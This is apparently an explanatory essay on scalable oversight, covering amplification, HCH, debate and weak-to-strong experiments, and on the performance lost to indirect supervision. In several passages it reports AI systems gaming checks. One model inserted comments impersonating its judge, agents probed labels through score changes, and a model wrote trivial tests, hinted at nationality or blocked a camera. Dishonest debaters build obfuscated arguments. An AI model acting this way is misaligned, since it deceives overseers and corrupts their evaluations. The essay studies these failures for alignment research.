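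*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the model for the sake of argument but doubts that it would be enough for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The training text contains no examples of one, so as the system's abilities grew, it would have to extrapolate how the Assistant would behave with them, and the result might differ from what humanity would want on reflection. A reply to the post points out that people who became far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. This is a fair answer to the objection about missing examples, but it doesn't refute the post's other point, that a network and a person may extrapolate differently from the same starting place.

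Persona selection would weaken Christiano's asymmetry considerably if it worked. A system that really cared about people could act on everything it knew, including facts it could not put into words, so its developers would not need to extract those facts to make it competitive. But they would still select the character by behaviour they could evaluate, so a character that cared only about appearing to care could pass, as an evaluation simulator can.

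## What is lost by aiming at what people would conclude after deliberating?

If developers cannot specify what is good for people, they might have a system pursue whatever people would endorse after a specified process of careful reflection, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The system then doesn't need a definition of what is good, but it must predict how people would deliberate. Developers have some data for that, because they can watch people deliberate.

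A system may have knowledge that people's deliberation would never reveal. If it acts on its prediction of what they would conclude, they don't benefit from that knowledge.

### Goals defined by a deliberation

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) outlines his construction, which starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places it in an environment where it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The system's utility function is whatever the simulated person finally settles on. Christiano defined the brain model as the simplest one that fits a record of the person's inputs and outputs, and he gave the simulated person access to powerful resources.

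The goal is in effect the output of a program that would take too long for anyone to finish running. A system could still reason about the output, as mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below 2^(2^100) without counting them.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not have obviously terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He later pointed out that a system able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The simulated person would also live very differently from anyone real, and so might reach bad conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the technical choices conceal moral ones. For example, hunger makes people reason worse and give less to others,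 which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about suffering.

The 2012 goal is well defined but not necessarily accessible. Developers cannot check its value even once during training, so it would be accessible only if a model that had learned from short deliberations generalized correctly to ones lasting centuries.

Amplification replaces the single long deliberation with many short ones that developers can run. They train a system to imitate a person who can consult many copies of the system, then repeat the step. Christiano gives the example of asking whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. If the current system, A, cannot answer the question directly, a person with access to A asks it how to measure solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms),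 and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form a better system, A⁺. Developers train a new model to give A⁺'s answers directly, and the person consults copies of that model in the next round.

Beth Barnes, who has worked on both amplification and debate, described the rounds in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates a person who can hand parts of a problem to the first model, so it stands in for a tree of people two levels deep, and each further round adds a level. The idealised limit is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". If H(*Q*, *S*) is the answer a person gives to question *Q* with access to system *S*, then

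HCH(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCH).

The person can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build this, but in 2016 Christiano thought it was the best available way to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement.

In debate, developers train two systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In Barnes's version of a travel-planning task, each system proposes a destination and criticises the other's proposal, so the judge does not have to work through every consideration alone. Christiano and Amodei describe both amplification and debate as ways to indirectly supervise tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly.

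A system trained by imitative amplification predicts what a person with helpers would come up with in the time allowed. A debater predicts what will convince the judge. Both are accessible, since developers can check the predictions by running the consultation or the debate. But both are proxies, because a plan could come out of the consultation or convince the judge without being good for people.

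### A penalty without any Goodhart failure

A reviewer writing under Christiano's 2020 essay points out a disadvantage that remains even if the proxy always matches its target. A paperclip maximiser reasons directly about how to make paperclips and can use everything it knows. A system trained by amplification reasons about human goals only through what it knows about the answers people would come up with. The reviewer calls the difference a performance penalty for indirection.

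Suppose a system has learned from vibration records that a bridge will fail within a year, and no engineer can interpret the pattern it relies on. Someone asks it what a committee of engineers would conclude after a year of deliberation, and it correctly predicts that they would declare the bridge safe. The system may have used a great deal of knowledge to make this prediction, but its knowledge that the bridge will fail has no effect on the answer.

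The direction of the penalty follows from a simple inequality. Let *I* be everything the system knows, *V*(*a*) the value of plan *a* to people, and *d* the plan that the deliberation would choose. Then

max over *a* of E[*V*(*a*) | *I*] ≥ E[*V*(*d*) | *I*],

because *d* is itself one of the plans on the left. By the system's own estimates, then, following the deliberation can never beat choosing directly, and it does equally well only when *d* is already among the best plans. The inequality does not say how large the gap is. It also compares the proxy with a system that pursues *V* itself, which developers do not know how to build. The comparison matters for competition because an unaligned system with an accessible goal can choose directly.

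An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose there are 100 plans to choose from, each worth *X* + *Z*, where *X* and *Z* are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system can determine both *X* and *Z*, but people can assess only *X*.

The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.51. A plan's true value, *X* + *Z*, has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 100 plans is worth √2 times 2.51, or 3.55, on average. If the system instead picks the plan that people would rate highest, *X* averages 2.51 and *Z* averages 0. The average loss is 1 − 1/√2, or 29 per cent.

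People expect the chosen plan to be worth 2.51, and on average it is, so there is no Goodhart failure here. Searching through more plans always helps them. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, by contrast, describes extremely bad possible worlds that meet every criterion people have set and would entice anyone who inspected them. An unconstrained search through possible worlds, like the one in Christiano's 2012 proposal, would eventually find some. In the *X* + *Z* example, a search could find a plan like this only if people's assessments of *X* were wrong.

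The percentage loss is the same however many plans there are. People can make up for it by searching more widely, but they would need about 3,000 plans to reach 3.55 by choosing on *X* alone. More generally, if people can assess a share *s* of the variance in a plan's value, the loss is 1 − √*s*. With the total variance and the number of plans unchanged:

| Share of the variance people can assess | Average value of the chosen plan | Loss |
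|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.55 | 0% |
| 90% | 3.36 | 5% |
| 50% | 2.51 | 29% |
| 10% | 1.12 | 68% |

The results also depend on the two parts being independent. If *X* and *Z* have a correlation of *r*, the loss in the original example becomes 1 − √((1 + *r*)/2). Hidden benefits may accompany visible ones, as when a well-run factory is both profitable and safe, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the loss to 13 per cent. If plans tend to achieve visible gains at the expense of hidden ones, a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 50 per cent. Only experiments can show which of these figures is closest to the loss in a real task.

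In the example, people cannot assess *Z* at all, and the reason does not matter. In practice, deliberation can fall short because it takes too much computation, because people never learn what the system knows, or because they hear of a good plan but have no adequate reason to accept it.

### The computation that deliberation takes

Amplification takes much more work than answering quickly. In one of Christiano's illustrations, amplifying a policy that runs in one second produces one that may take a day, 86,400 times as long. If each person in a tree asks ten questions and the tree extends six levels below the top, answering one question takes 1,111,111 people.

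Developers never have to run the whole tree, though. In each round, a person works with copies of the latest model, which stand in for all the levels below. The finished model then answers on its own, so most of the extra work happens during training, provided one model can compress what the tree does.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, which is how expensive a system is to produce, from performance competitiveness, which is how well it performs once built. An amplified model could be fast and cheap to use but too expensive to train. It could also be affordable to train but perform worse than its rivals, because it imitates the tree badly or because the tree's answers were not very good.

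Christiano expected imitation to involve a loss of the second kind. If *P* is an algorithm that predicts people, one can define a practical version of HCH as *P*'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting that same practical version. This version cannot be more capable than *P*, and his intuition was that it is probably less capable. He was more hopeful about a version he called max-HCH, in which a system searches for answers that the assisted person will rate highly. People may recognise good designs they would never have thought of, so rating wastes less of the system's ability than imitation does. But it also rewards answers that merely look good, so developers who reduce the loss this way take on more risk of a Goodhart failure.

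Debate requires much less work from the judge. In the tree with ten branches and six levels, the debaters can follow their disagreement down a single path, so the judge considers six steps instead of a million answers. The debaters still have to know which path to take.

This loss is most extreme in the 2012 proposal. A system that pursues a simulated person's conclusion must first estimate what that person would conclude after centuries of reflection, and if that estimate is vague, the system will act on a vague goal.

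### Knowledge that never enters the deliberation

More time would not help the bridge committee if nothing in its discussions led to the pattern in the vibration records. Christiano calls this kind of barrier an obstruction. He divides the policies that some type of model could implement into a weaker group and a stronger one. The division is an obstruction if amplifying a policy from the weaker group never gives a result as good as any policy in the stronger group, so developers who start in the weaker group stay there however many times they repeat the amplification.

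His example is a person whose brain stores a random yes-or-no answer for every possible sequence of bits. The only way to learn an answer is to read the person the sequence at one bit per second. If each consultation lasts *N* seconds, no arrangement of consultations will reveal the answer for a sequence of *N* + 1 bits.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the answers contain. If they are random noise, any other noise would work as well. If they encode details of the person's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because a system could still protect people and their influence, and learn the details later. The loss is serious if the answers contain information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it may lose to one that has it. In his 2020 essay, Christiano described the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge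 as an obstruction.

Hard concepts might also obstruct deliberation, even when all the facts are available. Christiano imagines people who have never encountered calculus trying to write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. Perhaps none of them can understand the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

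Christiano also tried to define the property a deliberation would need in order to leave nothing out, which he called ascription universality. Roughly, a family of question-answering systems has this property if, for every computation C, the system matched to C is better informed than C. He was mainly interested in systems only slightly more powerful than C, because one that needed vastly more computation would not be competitive.

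To apply this, one has to say what a computation believes. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position from the moves it chooses. Other methods would give different results, and Christiano requires the question-answerer to be better informed than C on every reasonable method. The question-answerer's own beliefs are its answers.

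"Better informed" also needs a definition, because even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes revise a particular estimate in the wrong direction. Let 𝔼 be the expectations of an outside observer, 𝔼₁ those of the question-answerer and 𝔼₂ those ascribed to C. For the observer, the question-answerer dominates C if

𝔼[*Y* | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[*Y*] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every bounded quantity *Y* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, finding out what C believes never gives the observer a reason to depart from the question-answerer's estimate. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a collapse at 2 per cent and the system's computations imply 60 per cent. If an observer who learned both numbers would move towards 60, the committee does not dominate the system.

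The definition depends on who the observer is, and Christiano hoped somebody would find a better definition. But he argued that this one was enough for its purpose, because an observer who accepts that the question-answerer dominates C does not expect a plan by C to trick the question-answerer, which was the original concern.

Some knowledge should pass this test without much trouble. Suppose C has found a rule that predicts bridge failures, and people can read both the rule and the records C learned from. If the rule gets all 20 yes-or-no cases right, random guessing would do as well only once in 2²⁰ (about a million) tries. That is enough evidence to overcome initial odds of a thousand to one against the rule. People can then use the rule to reach C's conclusion about the new bridge.

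Deliberation gets harder when the computation works with, say, atoms rather than concepts that people use. Christiano suggests that people would then need a hypothesis that connects atoms to persons, which they could test by seeing whether it explained anything else they knew about those persons. Deliberating about features that a network acquired only because they lowered its loss is harder still. People might have to repeat much of the training to discover that such a feature was reliable.

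Christiano therefore also considered designs with direct access to the network, such as debaters that share its weights or people who use tools to inspect it. He thought none of the practical designs he listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. So amplification and debate still face the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because whoever deliberates also has to find out what the network knows.

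### Good plans that nobody can justify

Suppose the system does tell the committee that the bridge will fail, but cannot explain why. Christiano compares this kind of knowledge to a programmer's intuition that some code will be hard to maintain. The programmer may have little to say in support of the intuition except that it is one of a large group of intuitions that have predicted well in the past.

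If the system had correctly predicted 50 bridge failures, the committee could sensibly close the bridge without understanding why. But there is no such record for decisions whose results people cannot check. A system could give the same warning because closing the bridge served some other goal it had, so a cautious committee has to refuse some good advice along with the bad.

The loss depends on which plans can be explained to people. Suppose there are again 100 plans with normally distributed values, and people can assess a plan fully, but only if someone can explain it to them. If a random 50 of the plans can be explained, the best of these averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of all 100, a loss of 10 per cent. If only ten can be explained, the average is 1.54 and the loss is 39 per cent. The loss would be greater if the best plans were the hardest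 to explain, which seems likely when their advantage comes from something people do not understand.

Debate tries to make more of the good plans justifiable. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on traces back to a context in which a person fully understood why it was correct. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways for non-expert evaluators to get correct and helpful answers from experts. Some debaters used an ambiguous term and chose its meaning later, depending on what the opponent said. To counter this, the researchers used cross-examination, which lets the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater about what it meant.

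Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem when they tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often construct a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Neither side knows which step is wrong, and any particular step is probably right. The honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is sound.

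Because of the obfuscated arguments problem, a judge will either accept some false conclusions by trusting long arguments or reject some true ones by distrusting them. Barnes and Christiano had no solution and thought the problem might be an important quantitative limit on both debate and amplification.

Theorists have since tried to design debates that avoid this. Early theoretical results showed that debate could in principle settle very hard questions if the honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that requirement for a large class of problems. In the simplest version, one debater writes out a computation whose steps may include appeals to human judgement. The opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs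 only a polynomial number of steps (a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem), even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. If people's judgements are partly random, the theorem also requires that small changes in the probabilities of those judgements have only a limited effect on the outcome.

This keeps the judge's work small, but someone has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. A polynomial number of steps can still be enormous. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, the number of steps for a problem of size 10 has 101 digits. A network may reach the answer quickly through computations that only another network could assess, while the version for human judges is far too long for anyone to produce. This could be true of the system that knows about the bridge.

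One can try to use the network's short computation as a guide to the long argument and explore only the parts in dispute. This brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because a debater can break a question into parts that the opponent cannot solve. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this with a debate in which a prover divides its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

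The estimator can doubt an argument's conclusion without finding the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the prover cannot reliably pick out a step for which that number is wrong. If the conclusion needs every step and we treat the steps as independent, its probability is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

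The authors prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the arguments meet certain stability conditions. An argument is stable if slightly changing the probabilities of its steps would not change the probability of its conclusion much. The argument with 1,000 steps is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would raise that of the conclusion from 37 to 90 per cent. An argument that holds as long as most of 1,000 independent measurements are right is stable, because the same change would barely affect its conclusion.

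A debate is sound if false claims lose, and complete if true claims can win. A participant in an online discussion of these results argued that obfuscated arguments should now threaten only completeness. If so, this is good news for safety, but the proxy still has a drawback, because a good plan may have no stable argument in its favour, and the people judging it will then turn it down.

Another participant did not think the new results should change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments very much. One possible reason is that a theorem may show that the estimator has an efficient strategy without showing that training will find it. The guarantees also depend on debaters playing well and judges answering the smallest questions correctly, and neither is certain in practice.

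### How far does human reasoning extend?

These costs shrink if long deliberation can discover most of what a capable system knows. The Alignment Newsletter's response to Christiano's essay favours this possibility. Its author often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning keeps working when extended far beyond its usual length. If it does, AI systems probably inherit this property, and the main danger is that they will apply their reasoning to goals that people do not share.

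Mathematics is the best example of what deliberation can achieve. A proof breaks a hard problem into a long series of simple steps, and mathematicians can build on results that took others decades. But many other subjects advance through observation. People can't learn how a bridge vibrates just by thinking about it, so they need either the AI system's data or time to collect their own, during which a rival can act.

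Amplification also requires more than long reflection by one person. Christiano was fairly optimistic that someone who thought for a very long time could exceed present human performance. In HCH, however, no single person thinks for long, so many short consultations must together achieve what long reflection would. Whether they can depends partly on organisation. Large organisations often work badly, and some critics expect HCH to share their problems, because it is hard to tell whose contribution was good even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing. Defenders reply that HCH has unlimited free labour and no conflicts of interest. That is true of idealised HCH, but developers who train a real system have to pay for the labour.

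Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubted that the parts of the proposal fit together, and could not see any concrete set-up in which they all worked at once. Christiano's answer to each objection resolved it locally but seemed to make some other difficulty worse. The choice between imitation and max-HCH could create such a conflict, because the version that wastes less of the system's ability also gives it more opportunity to mislead people.

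Christiano wrote in 2020 that he did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own. He expected both to eventually encounter inaccessible knowledge that amplification never produces, so the trained system would lack it. He did not think any other approach had made theoretical progress on this difficulty either. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, because it addresses the more obvious differences between people and the systems they train, such as speed, size and experience. He also thought there was a significant chance that the eventual solution would look entirely different.

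## How large is the cost of indirect supervision in experiments?

The losses in the example of 100 plans depend on invented numbers. To measure a real loss, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers, supervise a system only through a proxy, and score its work against the answers. They also measure how well the system does when trained directly on the answers, or how well a judge does with full access to the evidence. That score is the ceiling, and the cost of the proxy is the ceiling minus the score under indirect supervision.

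### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of a system that knows more than people do. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and varied in training compute by a factor of about ten million. Each experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
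2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave them the ceiling.

They reported the result as the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent, and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student has recovered half of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, and the other 10 points are the accuracy lost by using the proxy. If the gap were only two points, a student that recovered half of it would lose one point, so the fraction recovered does not by itself show how much accuracy is lost.

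A student that only copied its labels, including the mistakes, would recover nothing. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a large model has learned a great deal from its training text. It may already be able to tell friendly reviews from hostile ones, in which case the labels only need to indicate that this is the task, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

They were partly right. On 22 language datasets, on topics such as sentiment, common sense and ethics, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, students recovered over 40 per cent when they were close to the teacher in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, usually recovering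 about 10 per cent. This task is also the closest to how developers align systems in practice, because RLHF relies on such predictions.

Fairly simple changes to the training helped a lot on some tasks. One was to add a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, though it made results slightly worse for smaller students. Another change was to use a chain of models, each a little larger than the last and each labelling examples for the next. This helped in chess but added little on language tasks and nothing on chatbot preferences.

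Burns and colleagues also checked whether their students acted as evaluation simulators, copying the teacher's judgements. A student that always gave the right answer would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right. The actual students often agreed more than that, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student should not train for too long, because it will start to fit the teacher's errors.

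Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. If this trend continued, indirect supervision would get easier in one respect as systems improved. But *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a newer training method, finds that students improve more when the weak model is close to them in size.

### How much of the loss is due to poor methods?

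Few people had worked on this problem when Burns and colleagues published their results, so more effort might have removed some of the loss. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the problem. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, both open models from the Qwen family, and a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

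One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 per cent, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example. Where the teacher seems likely to be wrong, training relies more on the student's initial preference. If such a method works, the student must already have had most of the relevant information, and the earlier loss came from failing to elicit it.

However, the agents had indirect access to the answers, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. Some changed only one example's label and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test. But even a legitimate entry came from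 a long search guided by scores calculated from the correct answers.

Trying the methods on new tasks is therefore a fairer test. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in judging solutions to maths problems and 47 per cent in judging code. The second-best recovered 75 per cent on maths but made results worse on code, where the student's own first guesses were much weaker. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tried only one simple way of reading the model's initial preferences, so this is weak evidence of a limit. It does suggest that the 97 per cent result was unusually good.

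### Judges who cannot read the story

Debate and consultancy change what the supervisor sees, rather than how the student learns from flawed labels. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using questions about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The debaters and consultants could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the text, and the judge then chose between two answers.

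| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

With the unaided judge as the weak supervisor, debate recovered about 62 per cent of the gap for language-model judges, and consultancy about 13 per cent. For human judges, debate recovered 97 per cent of the gap if readers of the story would score 89 per cent, and 70 per cent if they would score 100 per cent. Khan and colleagues expected readers to score above 89 per cent, because they had kept only questions that every reader answered correctly when given enough time.

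They also varied how persuasive the advisers were, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This is encouraging for debate if training on a judge's approval makes systems more persuasive.

The marked quotations probably account for much of debate's success. The information the judge lacked was in a text, so debaters could quote it and a program could check the quotations. The system that knew the bridge would fail has nothing comparable to quote.

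### Judges who see the evidence but know less

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But this is a weak baseline, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 results as showing that debate does not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge.

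A fairer form of consultancy lets the adviser defend the answer it actually reached. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this version on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debates a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.)

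In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted, and a single critique did almost as well as a full debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense, because the critic's knowledge has little effect when the judge cannot or does not check its claims.

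Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent. When groups of participants cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

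These are real gains, but guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent. After the debate, people still chose wrongly on 42 per cent of questions, although the debaters presumably knew the correct answer to most of them. Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on this point was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent after, a difference that chance could easily produce, so it is unclear whether people had learned something about the topic or had only judged one argument to be better.

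Debate had mixed effects on model judges in the same study. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop may have been chance. Debate may still be worth using where its average gain is small, because it limits the damage from a consultant who is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about Covid and the climate, model judges gained more from a consultant who was right than from a debate, but lost much more when the consultant was wrong.

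### Training on a judge's verdicts

A judge that does well in a single debate may do badly once a system has learned the judge's weaknesses by training on thousands of its verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67 per cent of the problems on its own. The model being trained, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

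In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. If the judge gave the solution a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. For the ceiling, an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate, and 77.3 per cent with the checker. Debate therefore reduced the accuracy lost to the proxy by 45 per cent, from 4.7 to 2.6 points. Training on the judge's verdicts recovered 56 per cent of the gap without debate and 76 per cent with it, by Burns and colleagues' measure, which starts from the judge's own accuracy of 67 per cent.

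Peak accuracy understates the difference between debate and the baseline. In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. This is reward hacking, a Goodhart failure in which a system finds ways of earning reward that its designers did not intend. Developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

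Debate training took longer to reach its peak because the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. In early trials, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will usually teach critics to exploit the judge.

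Another experiment used the correct answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The model could evidently acquire the knowledge but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from. This resembles the loss from good plans that nobody can justify, but in a subject where every answer can be checked.

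### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves in advance

Reward hacking gets harder to notice when it takes several steps, because an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent this by deliberately giving up some performance. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whatever sequence of actions brings the highest total reward, so at step *i* it trains a system to maximise the expected value of

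*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where *T* is the last step. MONA trains the system at each step to maximise only

*r*ᴵᵢ + *r*ᴬᵢ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer at the time.

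The researchers tried this in three settings.

- **Code.** A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high reward with bad programs. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.
- **Loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.
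- **Blocks.** A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw the block go in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second block. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped.

The approval used in MONA must not depend on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the outcome. The hints about nationality came back because they now earned approval. MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as a program that hard-codes the expected outputs of its tests.

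Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to illustrate how a system trained with MONA could miss good strategies. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer approving moves in advance would probably have rejected it, so a system trained with MONA would have found such a move difficult or impossible to learn. But in all three of their experimental settings, the strategies lost under MONA were ones the designers did not want. The loan model, for instance, scored lower because it obeyed a rule, so its score doesn't measure how often a good plan would look bad to its overseer.

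The block-pushing task gives some evidence on poor foresight, since the researchers could add errors to the overseer's estimates. When the errors were large, an agent that looked only one step ahead no longer performed well. Planning several steps ahead could restore its performance, and there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did the task properly without learning to block the camera. In a more complicated task, developers would have to find that range without seeing clearly which behaviour was cheating.

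### Losses from safety training

Anthropic has also had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Such training can make a model worse at other things. Suppose a model reasons in writing before it answers, and solves 80 of 100 maths problems before developers train it to refuse dangerous requests but only 74 afterwards. The safety training may have altered parameters that the maths relied on, or taught the model to write shorter reasoning or to refuse harmless questions. None of these explanations involves inaccessible knowledge about the maths. Kenton and colleagues suspect a similar problem in debate training, where the solver and the critic share one set of parameters and may interfere with each other's learning.

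Developers can detect such a loss by repeating the test, and may be able to reduce it by mixing maths problems into the safety training. They have no comparable remedy when a system cannot use some of its knowledge because its proxy does not reflect that knowledge. Adding the two losses into a single measure of the performance lost to alignment would therefore be misleading.

### Why the figures do not apply to questions nobody can check

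| Experiment | Proxy | Ceiling | Loss | What the loss reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chatbot preferences | Small model's labels | Training on correct labels | About 90% of the gap | Partly effort, since better training reduced it |
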